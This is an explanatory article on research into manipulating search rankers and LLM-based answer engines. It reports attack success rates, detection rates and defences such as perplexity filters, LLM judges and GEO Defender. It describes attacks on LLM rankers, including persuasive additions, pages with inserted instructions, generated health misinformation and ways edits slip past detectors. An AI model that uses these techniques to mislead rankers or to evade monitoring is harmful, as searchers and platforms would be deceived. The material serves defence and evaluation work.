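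Cost is not a serious obstacle to rating short texts. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per rating. At that price, ten ratings for each of 100 edits at five cut-offs would cost $300. Long web pages would cost more because raters need more time to compare them.

Every attack in a comparison should face the same similarity cut-off. When Morris and colleagues tested the search methods of TextFooler and GeneticAttack under the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often. On single-sentence film reviews, it succeeded in 95.0% of attempts under TextFooler's loose limits, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's search, and in 12.0% compared with 10.6% under the strict limits. The higher success rates that TextFooler's developers had reported came from accepting edits that GeneticAttack would have rejected, not from a better search method.

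## Does keeping the content make an attack harder to detect?

Keeping a page's content does little by itself to hide an edit, because a detector usually has only the edited page and can't compare it with the original. For example, a spam filter would give the lightly edited cactus page the same score whether the original was the Finwell advertisement (a similarity of 0.90) or a page about garden furniture (a similarity of perhaps 0.30).

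Fidelity can still help hide an attack indirectly, because most pages look ordinary and the text kept from them usually does too. But one garbled line can reveal an edit even if every other sentence is intact. A search engine that had stored an earlier copy could detect the change, but honest publishers also revise their pages, so a change alone would be weak evidence of an attack.

### What can give an edit away

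A detector can use several signals without the original:

- Query-term density is the share of a page's words that come from the query. Keyword stacking raises it sharply.
- Perplexity, or how surprising a language model finds the text, rises with random or garbled words.
- Grammar checkers count errors, and acceptability models estimate whether a text is well formed.
- Coherence is how well a sentence fits the text around it. Even a fluent sentence can be out of place.
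- A language-model judge answers a direct question about the page, such as whether its text is meant to influence a ranking.

For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/(n − 1)) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

where the sum runs from the second token and p is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. Because this is an average, a long page can hide a short burst of nonsense. Suppose an attacker adds ten tokens with a perplexity of 20,000 to a page with a perplexity of 40. If the page has 58 tokens, the overall figure rises to about 100. If it has 400, the figure rises only to about 47, which many honest pages exceed. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, avoid this problem by scoring ten tokens at a time and using the worst score.

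### PRADA and an old spam filter

In 2022, Wu and colleagues ran OSD, a 2009 spam filter that scores a page by its terms, on PRADA's synonym swaps and on long documents edited with repeated query terms. At the loosest of seven settings, the filter caught 7.1% of PRADA's edits and 81.0% of the repeated-term edits. At the strictest, it caught 19.2% of PRADA's edits and 99.4% of the repeated-term edits.

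This test favours PRADA. A run of 50 query words is about the easiest thing for a term-based filter to detect, while PRADA adds a query word only if it is a near-synonym of a word already on the page. PRADA's typical fault is bad grammar, which such a filter doesn't check. In the published example, one sentence became "what kind of government did japan has".

Wu and colleagues don't report how many untouched documents the filter flagged. If it flagged 7% of them at the loosest setting, it couldn't detect PRADA. Their human test did include untouched documents, and annotators marked 12% of these as attacked, compared with 15% of PRADA's documents and 94% of the repeated-term documents. PRADA's documents were therefore almost as inconspicuous as untouched ones, although the same annotators often judged them less than fully consistent with the originals. Readers and filters can both miss a change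 of meaning because they don't have the original to compare.

### The detection tests in the CRAFT study

PRADA did much worse in 2026, when Bigdeli and colleagues measured the language quality of edited MS MARCO passages. The table shows their results alongside the average edit distance for mid-ranked passages.

| Text | Edit distance | Grammar problems | Perplexity | Acceptability (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
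| Original | – | 2.2 | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| PRADA | 13.1 | 8.5 | 118.4 | 0.5 |
| Brittle-BERT | 11.6 | 5.6 | 135.3 | 0.2 |
| PAT | 6.3 | 3.4 | 54.7 | 0.5 |
| IDEM | 11.6 | 2.4 | 43.7 | 0.7 |
| EMPRA | 29.8 | 4.0 | 40.0 | 0.6 |
| AttChain | 38.8 | 2.1 | 46.5 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT-Qwen | 19.1 | 2.2 | 44.8 | 0.7 |
| CRAFT-Llama | 19.9 | 2.2 | 42.5 | 0.8 |

Text length probably explains much of the difference from 2022. PRADA changed about 4% of the words in the long documents that the annotators read, but 13 changes would affect more than a fifth of the words in an average passage.

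Brittle-BERT and IDEM are the most useful pair to compare for separating fidelity from detectability. Both add an average of 11.6 tokens to mid-ranked passages, keep every original word in place, and have a BERTScore that rounds to 0.9. But Brittle-BERT's strings of trigger words triple the perplexity, while IDEM's sentences lower it slightly. When Bigdeli and colleagues used the acceptability model as a detector, so few of Brittle-BERT's pages passed (4%) that they left the attack out of their results chart. CRAFT-Llama had the highest pass rate, and the rates for EMPRA and AttChain were much lower.

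They give no false-positive rate (the share of untouched passages rejected) for this detector. It mainly tests fluency, because it was trained to tell well-formed sentences from badly formed ones. On the tax-form page, IDEM added a circular sentence saying that income tax returns are required for receipt of an income tax return, and the page's acceptability score rose from 0.87 to 0.89.

Bigdeli and colleagues then ran OSD on 100 passages, using only the stronger attacks. It flagged CRAFT's passages about as often as the originals, IDEM's somewhat more often, and EMPRA's and AttChain's more often still. They attribute the higher rates for EMPRA and AttChain to the amount of wording these attacks add. They again give no numerical false-positive rate, but they avoided settings that would have wrongly flagged many originals. EMPRA had the lowest perplexity of all the attacks, but this did not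 protect it from OSD, which filters by terms.

### GEO-Bench: fifteen methods and one judge

When a large language model does the ranking, an attacker can also try to persuade it. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods on 729 target items, mostly products, in 83 lists of seven to ten items. The ranker ordered each list ten times, with the items shuffled, and the researchers took the target's median position before and after the edit. The methods fall into three groups:

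- Three attacks use the ranker's gradients to build a string of tokens, which they add to the item's description.
- Two attacks have a language model write a persuasive addition. Zero-Shot makes one attempt, while TAP tries many and develops the ones that rank best.
- Ten methods rewrite the description in a set style, such as adding statistics or quotations, with no access to the ranker. Honest sellers can use these too.

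Rank gain is the number of positions gained divided by L − 1, where L is the length of the list, so a move from last place to first scores 1.

The judge, another language model called Qwen2.5-14B, estimated how likely each description was to contain text meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. Nimase and colleagues report its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random edited description above a random original. They also set a threshold at which it wrongly flagged 6% of the originals, and calculated how much gain would remain if the platform restored the original text of every flagged item. The last column is for the judge combined with a list of promotional keywords, at a false-positive rate of about 10%.

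| Method | Type of edit | Rank gain | AUROC | Flagged by judge | Gain left after judge | Gain left after judge and keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF (gradients) | Addition | 0.026 | 0.90 | 55% | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| StealthRank (gradients) | Addition | 0.031 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Zero-Shot | Addition | 0.053 | 0.80 | 15% | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| TAP, Llama as writer | Addition | 0.179 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.054 |
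| TAP, Qwen as writer | Addition | 0.177 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Content Improvement | Rewrite | 0.125 | 0.91 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Quotes | Rewrite | 0.105 | 0.98 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Citations | Rewrite | 0.098 | 0.93 | 63% | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Statistics | Rewrite | 0.090 | 0.96 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative | Rewrite | 0.083 | 0.72 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| LLM Guidance | Rewrite | 0.079 | 0.83 | 18% | 0.075 | 0.046 |

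The table omits four rewriting styles that gained almost nothing and a gradient attack that produced valid text for only 30 items. TAP's gain of 0.179 means moving up about 1.6 places in a list of ten. These gains depend heavily on the set-up. For example, one set of StealthRank texts gained an average of 0.25 under StealthRank's own evaluation script but 0.05 under the shared one.

Every method that gained at least 0.05 had an AUROC above 0.70, so the judge can distinguish effective edits from clean text to some degree. Filtering is harder because the few highest-scoring originals, which sound most like sales talk, determine the threshold. An edit can score well above a typical original and still fall below that threshold. Content Improvement, which combines several styles, has an AUROC of 0.91, yet the judge flagged only 31% of its edits. Most of the flagged edits hadn't raised the item's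 ranking, so nearly all the gain survived.

The keyword list caught 74% of Content Improvement's edits but only 19% of the edits that added statistics. Using both filters therefore works better than using either alone, although it also flags more text that isn't an attack. Even with both filters, TAP with Qwen as the writer kept almost half its gain.

Thresholds also transfer badly between collections. When Nimase and colleagues set the judge to flag 5% of the originals in four datasets, it flagged 43% of the originals in the fifth, which contains 30 products. The keyword list flagged 20% of the originals in a collection that includes news and debate articles, probably because the list contains ordinary words such as *first* and *must*.

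The judge and the four rankers are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer judge might detect more attacks. However, none of the attackers tried to fool the judge, and one that did would probably be harder to detect.

Bigdeli and colleagues also suggest detecting attacks by comparing independently trained rankers and looking for pages that only one of them favours. In the GEO-Bench results, adding quotations gained 0.105 with the main ranker but lost 0.103 with a cross-encoder, so the disagreement might expose it. But TAP and Content Improvement gained more than 0.12 with both, so comparing these two rankers would miss them.

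### Looking for persuasion

Yu and colleagues' defence, published in the same month as GEO-Bench, uses a more specific judge. It scores each description for stacked endorsements, claims of popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors, and step-by-step reasoning that leads to a purchase. Two simpler checks look for garbled text and for unusually dense query terms and specifications. The system moves flagged items to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason, which a seller could contest.

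The defence was tested on additions that either argue for a product or imitate a customer's review. These attacks leave the original description whole, but the defence caught 89.6% of the arguments and 96.2% of the reviews. It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of honest texts, but most items on a shopping site are presumably honest. If one item in 1,000 were manipulated, the system would flag 12 or 13 honest items for every manipulated one it caught.

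Detection was weaker on web passages, at 50.0% for arguments and 77.1% for reviews. The judge also misses edits that contain no argument, including rewrites that only sound assertive. This is consistent with GEO-Bench, where the Authoritative style had the lowest AUROC of the effective methods.

### A defence for search engines that write answers

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) study rewritten pages that keep the original facts and contain no hidden instructions. In their experiments, a reranker chose five of ten pages and a language model wrote an answer citing them. An attack succeeded if the answer cited the rewritten page.

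A perplexity filter flagged rewritten pages less often than untouched ones, catching 15 of 616 rewritten pages (2.4%) but flagging 4.5% of the untouched pages. Li and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of untouched pages in a separate sample, so this is another case of a threshold that didn't transfer.

Their own defence, GEO Defender, trains a reranker to place both an original page and another relevant page above the original's rewritten version. An extra term in the training discourages it from changing the order of the two unmanipulated pages. The reranker needs originals only for training. When it runs, it has just the current page and the query, so it must rely on whatever traces the rewriting methods leave in the text.

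The second part is a set of written rules for the model that composes the answer. They describe warning signs, features that suggest an honest page, and when to use a doubtful page only as a fallback. Another language model drafts and revises the rules by comparing successes and failures on 36 training cases.

Across five answering models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 50.3% to 6.2%. It also protected substantially against four rewriting methods it had not been trained on.

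To measure the defence's effect on honest pages, meaning those that were not rewritten, Li and colleagues counted citations of these pages and divided by the number in answers written before any page was rewritten. The defence raised the average from 87.8% to 94.1%, but on GPT-5.5 the figure fell from 89.7% to 86.7%. On that model, the reranker alone kept 98.8% of honest citations and the rules alone kept 78.0%, which suggests that the rules caused the loss. A general warning about manipulated sources reduced honest citations further, to 71.7%, and lowered the attack success rate only from 45.5% to 36.4%.

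A total can hide losses to particular pages, because it doesn't change if one honest page loses all its citations and another gains as many. Li and colleagues acknowledge that statistics, citations and an authoritative tone are also common on good, honest pages, but they don't report how often the reranker demotes such pages. They also count every rewritten page in their test as an attack, although an honest publisher could use the same methods.

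The answers changed little in quality on average. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, rated about half of them comparable to answers generated without any rewritten page, a quarter better and a quarter worse.

### Fidelity, fluency and detectability

These three properties aren't reliably correlated. Across the eight attacks in the CRAFT comparison, those that changed fewer tokens tended to produce less fluent pages, with a rank correlation of about −0.5 between edit distance and perplexity. Eight attacks are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support the idea that smaller edits read more naturally.

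GEO-Bench does not measure how similar an edited description is to the original, but the type of edit gives some indication. StealthRank keeps every word of the description, and the judge flagged all of its edits. The Authoritative style rewrites the whole description, and the judge flagged 10% of its rewrites, compared with 6% of untouched descriptions.

Fluency helps an attack evade detectors that flag bad writing, but not those that flag persuasion. Descriptions with added quotations had about 30% lower perplexity than the originals, but the judge still scored them above clean text 98% of the time.

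Fidelity and fluency fell together when Bigdeli and colleagues moved from easier to harder targets. The sentences they generated to train CRAFT raised perplexity by 14% in mid-ranked passages and by 31% in bottom-ranked ones, which also had slightly lower BERTScores. Perplexity probably rose more in bottom-ranked passages because a sentence written for the query is more surprising in a passage on another subject. The average acceptability score hardly changed in either group, so a detector based on that score would probably have missed the difference.

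## Is it still an attack if the page becomes more relevant?

An edit can raise a page's rank by making the page a better result. Suppose the cactus shop keeps its whole advertisement and adds one true sentence:

> Finwell pots keep soil moist for weeks. Order before Friday for free delivery. Water a cactus every two weeks in summer.

The original words all remain in order, so ROUGE-L recall is 1. If the page climbs from position 60 to 15, it may deserve the new position, because it now answers the query. A study that reports only fidelity and rank gain would still count this as an excellent attack. Fidelity to the original can't show that the ranker made a mistake, so someone also has to judge how relevant the edited page is. Attack studies often leave this out. PRADA's annotators, for example, did not grade whether a page answered the query.

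### Deserved and undeserved rank

A page deserves its new rank if no page it has overtaken serves the searcher better. This is a separate matter from whether the original content survives, so there are four combinations:

| | Higher rank deserved | Higher rank undeserved |
|---|---|---|
| **Original content preserved** | The shop adds a true watering tip | The shop changes *moist* to *watered* and adds *cactus*, but the page still gives no answer |
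| **Original content changed** | The shop replaces its advertisement with accurate watering advice | The shop replaces its advertisement with advice to water a cactus every day |

A fidelity score separates the rows but not the columns. An advertiser needs the top row, while a researcher who wants to expose a flaw in a ranker needs the right-hand column. Attack papers usually assume that their successes belong in the top right-hand cell. A direct test of that assumption would count a success only if the edited page also satisfies

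Rel(q, d′) < max Rel(q, c),

where Rel is a human relevance grade and c ranges over the pages that d′ overtook. The light edit of the cactus page overtakes 45 pages, and a single page of good watering advice among them would be enough to show an error. If none of the 45 answers the query either, the ranker has only reshuffled useless pages. Judges would have to grade the edited page afresh, because any existing label describes the old text. On MS MARCO they would also have to grade most of the overtaken pages, which have no label.

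The test is easier for products, which have merits apart from their descriptions. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) describes SafeGEO, a benchmark that holds each product's attributes and usefulness fixed and measures how far the target is promoted. Any promotion therefore can't be due to a better product. A web page can't be separated from its text in this way, because the text is what the searcher came for.

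### Editing in the open

Research on competitive search treats a better rank as a legitimate goal for page authors, who watch the rankings for a query and openly revise their pages in response. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) analyzes only "white-hat" edits, which it defines as edits that do not degrade a document's quality or harm the search setting more generally.

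In *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020), Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues describe what they believe was the first automatic editor of this kind. They concede that "black-hat" techniques can expose weaknesses in rankers but argue that such work, which would include most of the attacks described so far, has no place in scientific publications.

Their editor replaces one sentence of a page with a sentence from a page ranked above it. (They note that copying would raise copyright problems outside an experiment.) For each possible swap in the training data, they recorded r, the number of positions gained in a list of five, and c, a coherence grade from 0 to 4. The coherence grade came from two tasks. Annotators tried to pick out the original from the two versions of a page, and they also tried to spot the replacement sentence in the new version alone. The more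 annotators the swap fooled, the higher the grade. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the training label is

label = (1 + β²)rc / (r + β²c).

With β = 1, as in the main experiments, the label is the harmonic mean of the rank and coherence grades. A swap that gains four positions but has a coherence of 0 gets a label of 0, where a plain average would give it 2, so a gain in rank can't make up for a complete loss of coherence. Goren and colleagues also list fidelity as a goal, but they don't optimise for it directly. They rely on the replacement being short and similar to the text around it, so a sentence that reversed the meaning of the original could still be accepted.

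The editor was tested on 113 student-written pages for 31 queries. Scaled promotion is the number of positions a page gained divided by the most it could have gained, with falls counted as negative.

| Editor | Scaled promotion | Judged relevant | Judged good quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 | 82.3% | 100% |
| Students | 0.034 | 79.6% | 99.1% |
| Trained for coherence only | 0.145 | 97.3% | 97.3% |
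| Trained for rank only | 0.340 | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| Trained for both | 0.309 | 99.1% | 98.2% |

The unedited pages moved because other students revised theirs. The editor trained for both goals increased the number of relevant pages from 93 to 112, so some of its rank gain was probably deserved. But relevance doesn't explain the whole gain, because the coherence-only editor produced nearly as many relevant pages as the rank-only editor and achieved less than half as much promotion. The ranking evidently also depended on something that the annotators' yes-or-no relevance grade did not capture, such as the number of query terms.

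In live contests on 15 queries, the editor moved its pages from an average position of 3.13 to 2.67 in lists of five. The share of relevant pages stayed at 13 in 15, so the pages rose without a measured gain in relevance.

### Language models as editors

Bardas and colleagues replaced the sentence-swapping editor with GPT-4o. It rewrote pages using past rankings as a guide, with instructions to stay very close to the original. The prompts for their Pairwise editor included pairs of earlier pages and which of the two had ranked higher, while those for their Listwise editor included whole ranked lists. The faithfulness scores in the table are OrigFaith, their entailment-based measure.

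| Test | Editor | Scaled promotion | Faithfulness | Judged relevant | Judged good quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, LambdaMART ranker | Sentence replacement | 0.309 | 0.786 | – | – |
| Offline, LambdaMART ranker | Pairwise | 0.345 | 0.570 | – | – |
| Offline, LambdaMART ranker | Listwise | 0.315 | 0.616 | – | – |
| Offline, E5 ranker | Pairwise | 0.241 | 0.623 | – | – |
| Offline, E5 ranker | Listwise | 0.341 | 0.711 | – | – |
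| Live, E5 ranker | Pairwise | 0.098 | 0.839 | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Live, E5 ranker | Students facing Pairwise | 0.029 | 0.821 | 64.2% | 92.5% |
| Live, E5 ranker | Listwise | 0.050 | 0.875 | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Live, E5 ranker | Students facing Listwise | −0.013 | 0.865 | 66.0% | 73.2% |

On the LambdaMART contests, the language-model editor Pairwise had slightly higher promotion than sentence replacement. That gain was not statistically significant, but its loss of faithfulness was. Bardas and colleagues also chose both editors from 192 candidates by their promotion in these same offline contests, so the results probably overstate the editors' promotion.

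Faithfulness was much higher in the new test, the live contests. The students' pages were more faithful too, so the setting probably explains most of the difference. The editors joined in the fifth round, when the pages may already have stabilized. The faithfulness score also compares each page only with its previous version. If each round's losses were independent, three rounds at 0.839 would leave about 0.59 of the content supported by the starting page.

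The editors' pages were relevant more often than the students' pages, and attack studies lack this kind of evidence. But this doesn't show that editing made the pages more relevant, because they were compared with other people's pages, not with their own earlier versions. The figures are consistent with 45 pages per editor, and the study does not mark the difference in relevance as statistically significant.

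*RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models directly on a ranker's preferences and ran 30-round contests between five editors. Some of the pages were scored for relevance from 0 to 3, according to how many of three annotators judged them relevant. In the last round of one set of contests, the trained editor came first for 72% of queries with an average relevance of 2.23, while an untrained rival came first for 14% with an average of 2.30. In another set, the figures were 66% and 2.80 for the trained editor and 6% and 2.77 for the untrained rival. The trained editor was therefore winning for reasons other than relevance, but its wins don't prove that the ranker erred, since either order is acceptable when two pages are equally relevant.

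Some of the lost faithfulness comes from the editor's limited ability rather than from a conflict between ranking and faithfulness. In a single-round test, the trained Mistral model (8 billion parameters) had a scaled promotion of 0.266 and a faithfulness of 0.408. Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), with no special training, reached 0.296 and 0.936, beating the students on both measures. Size alone doesn't guarantee such results, since Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) had a faithfulness of only 0.666 and its pages fell in the ranking.

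### Wording, stance or facts

These studies measure fidelity against the original page, but that could mean fidelity to its wording, its stance or its facts. A paraphrase changes only the wording. A shop that still recommends its pots but invents an award for them keeps its stance while adding a false claim. If the shop instead replaces the recommendation with a list of the pots' dimensions, the page keeps its facts but loses its stance.

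In *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) study FSAP, an attack in which a language model writes new pages of health misinformation. These pages have no original to compare them with, so fidelity can only mean stance. A page is faithful if it takes the intended false position on whether a treatment works. They tested the pages on 49 health topics from two TREC evaluations whose assessors had labelled documents as helpful or harmful.

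These labels matter because ordinary relevance grades don't measure truth. A page claiming that vitamin D cures COVID-19 is on topic for a query about that claim. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) quotes guidelines that require a helpful document to agree with medical consensus and be credible and useful. A false page that outranks a helpful one is ranked too high by this standard, though perhaps not by a purely topical one.

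Pages from the main version of FSAP outranked about 90% of the helpful pages on average. When GPT-4o wrote them, 85.2% of the pages on the 2021 topics took the intended stance. A second version, which was given harmful examples on the same topic, reached 98.7%. When a DeepSeek model wrote the main version's pages on the 2020 topics, only 31.1% took the intended stance, but the pages still outranked about 95% or more of the helpful ones. More than two-thirds of these pages failed to deliver the attacker's message, and any that gave accurate information instead may have deserved their rank, yet a count of outranked pages treats them all as successes. GPT-4o also judged the stances, including those of pages it had written, so the stance percentages are approximate.

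The study also tested pages made by reversing the facts in helpful ones. These outranked 59% to 72% of the helpful pages. If truth had no effect on ranking, a lightly altered copy of a helpful page should outrank about half of them, so reversing the facts did not seem to hurt the ranking.

### Rewarding false content

Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *VerTox*, turn the fidelity requirement upside down. They train small language models to write a page that outranks the best existing one and contradicts it. If h(a, b) is a model's score, from 0 to 1, for how well text a supports text b, the reward for corrupting the facts is

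½[(1 − h(d, d′)) + (1 − h(d′, d))].

Checking support in both directions catches deletions, which OrigFaith misses. Suppose support is 0.9 where the texts agree and 0.1 where they don't. Adding a false sentence to an intact page makes d′ poorly supported by d, but d′ still supports d, so the score is 0.5. Deleting the facts also gives 0.5. Replacing them with false ones makes support low in both directions, so the score is 0.9. Researchers who want to preserve a page's facts could use the same formula and aim for a low score.

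The results depend heavily on what counts as success. The paper's near-perfect success rates include every page that outranks the lowest-ranked relevant page. By that measure, replacing 30% of a page's tokens at random succeeded for 60% of TREC queries, though such pages never ranked first. Pages from VerTox's best model ranked first for 89% of queries on average against a commercial embedding model from Cohere, and for 68% against RankLLaMA, a ranker built on a large language model.

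Huang and colleagues also measured how the false pages affected answers. Two language models answered 100 questions from retrieved pages. Their accuracy reached 0.70 with the original pages but stayed near 0.30 when the false pages were included. This is good evidence that the false pages did not deserve their high ranks, because a page that did should not make the answers so much worse. It also partly makes up for the lack of human checks on whether the pages were false.

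VerTox was less successful when the original page answered the query directly and concisely, because such a page already has a high relevance score and a false page has little room to do better. Huang and colleagues base this on individual failures and don't report how often it happens. Still, it suggests that a page with a plain answer may deserve a high rank and also be hard to displace.

### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

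The same rewrite can count as white-hat editing in one study and as an attack in another. Bardas and colleagues call a language model's rewrites legitimate if they preserve quality, while Li and colleagues treat every rewritten page in their tests as malicious. Nimase and colleagues describe stylistic rewrites as free of adversarial intent but still test them as "white-hat ranking manipulation". The disagreement is partly about whether an edit's intent, method or effect should determine if it counts as an attack.

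*Position* (2026), a paper on the risks of generative engine optimisation (editing pages so that AI search systems feature them more prominently), uses truthfulness and verifiability to separate benign edits from attacks. It describes benign publishers as clarifying facts and adding legitimate citations. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) takes a similar view, and its instructions for rewriting forbid invented quotations, invented sources and unverifiable numbers. But these instructions can't guarantee that a rewrite stays faithful, and the paper leaves optimisation under a faithfulness constraint to future work.

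*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case that optimisation can be harmless. Its system, AutoGEO, compares pages that an AI search engine uses heavily with pages it uses little, and turns the differences into rules, such as covering a topic comprehensively. A language model rewrites pages to follow these rules. On research questions with a Gemini engine, the rewritten pages' visibility rose from 20.2 to 43.8, and five of six measures of the answer's quality improved. Two attacks that insert instructions into a page raised visibility to only about 31 and lowered most of the quality scores.

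Training rewards a smaller version of AutoGEO for keeping the original text's key points. Removing that reward lowered visibility slightly, from 38.5 to 37.8, so keeping the content did not reduce visibility in this test.

Cooperation was less complete with a Claude engine, where precision, a measure of the answer's faithfulness, fell from 96.5 to 85.0. Good answers also don't show that the rewritten page deserved its extra prominence. Each answer drew on five pages, and the starting average of 20 suggests visibility is a share of a total. If so, the visibility of the other four pages fell from about 20 each to 14, and the study doesn't test whether they deserved that drop.

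Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, treat AutoGEO, which Xiong also worked on, as the attacker. They let it rewrite shopping pages for five rounds against an engine that warned its answering model about manipulation. Unsupported claims built up, and the quality of both pages and answers fell below that of the untouched versions. *E-GEO* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, that telling the engine to flag questionable content pushed optimised product descriptions towards non-manipulative prose. The two findings may be compatible, since a description can have a neutral tone and still contain invented facts.

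Xu and colleagues also explain why a platform may tolerate some manipulation. In simplified notation, their model gives the platform's best penalty for signs of manipulation as

α = max{0, (B − kρ) / C}.

B is the visibility that manipulators lose as the penalty increases, ρ is the correlation between signs of manipulation and real quality, k is the harm from penalising good pages by mistake, and C is a positive constant. If good pages often look optimised, ρ is high and the best penalty is smaller, reaching zero once ρ exceeds B/k.

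Under the proposed remedy, the platform also compares each page with its earlier version and rewards changes that make facts from the earlier version easier to find. A page selling earphones would earn credit for stating the battery life, sweat resistance and weight if the old page contained them, but not for "expert-recommended". On shopping queries with a Gemini engine, this reduced the rewritten pages' visibility by 14.4% and left it 2.2% above its level before any rewriting. Removing suspicious pages cut their visibility by half and left it far below its original level. Average answer quality improved only slightly, from 0.506 with a warning to 0.520.

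The reward was necessary, but without the penalty for manipulation, publishers collected it and kept manipulating. When the platform accepted a supporting page written by the attacker as evidence, it missed many false claims, so Xu and colleagues check a page's facts only against its own earlier version.

An edit therefore earns credit only if it is faithful to the original page, which is a stricter test than relevance. The cactus shop would earn credit for making its delivery offer easier to find, but not for adding a true watering tip, because the tip wasn't on the original page.
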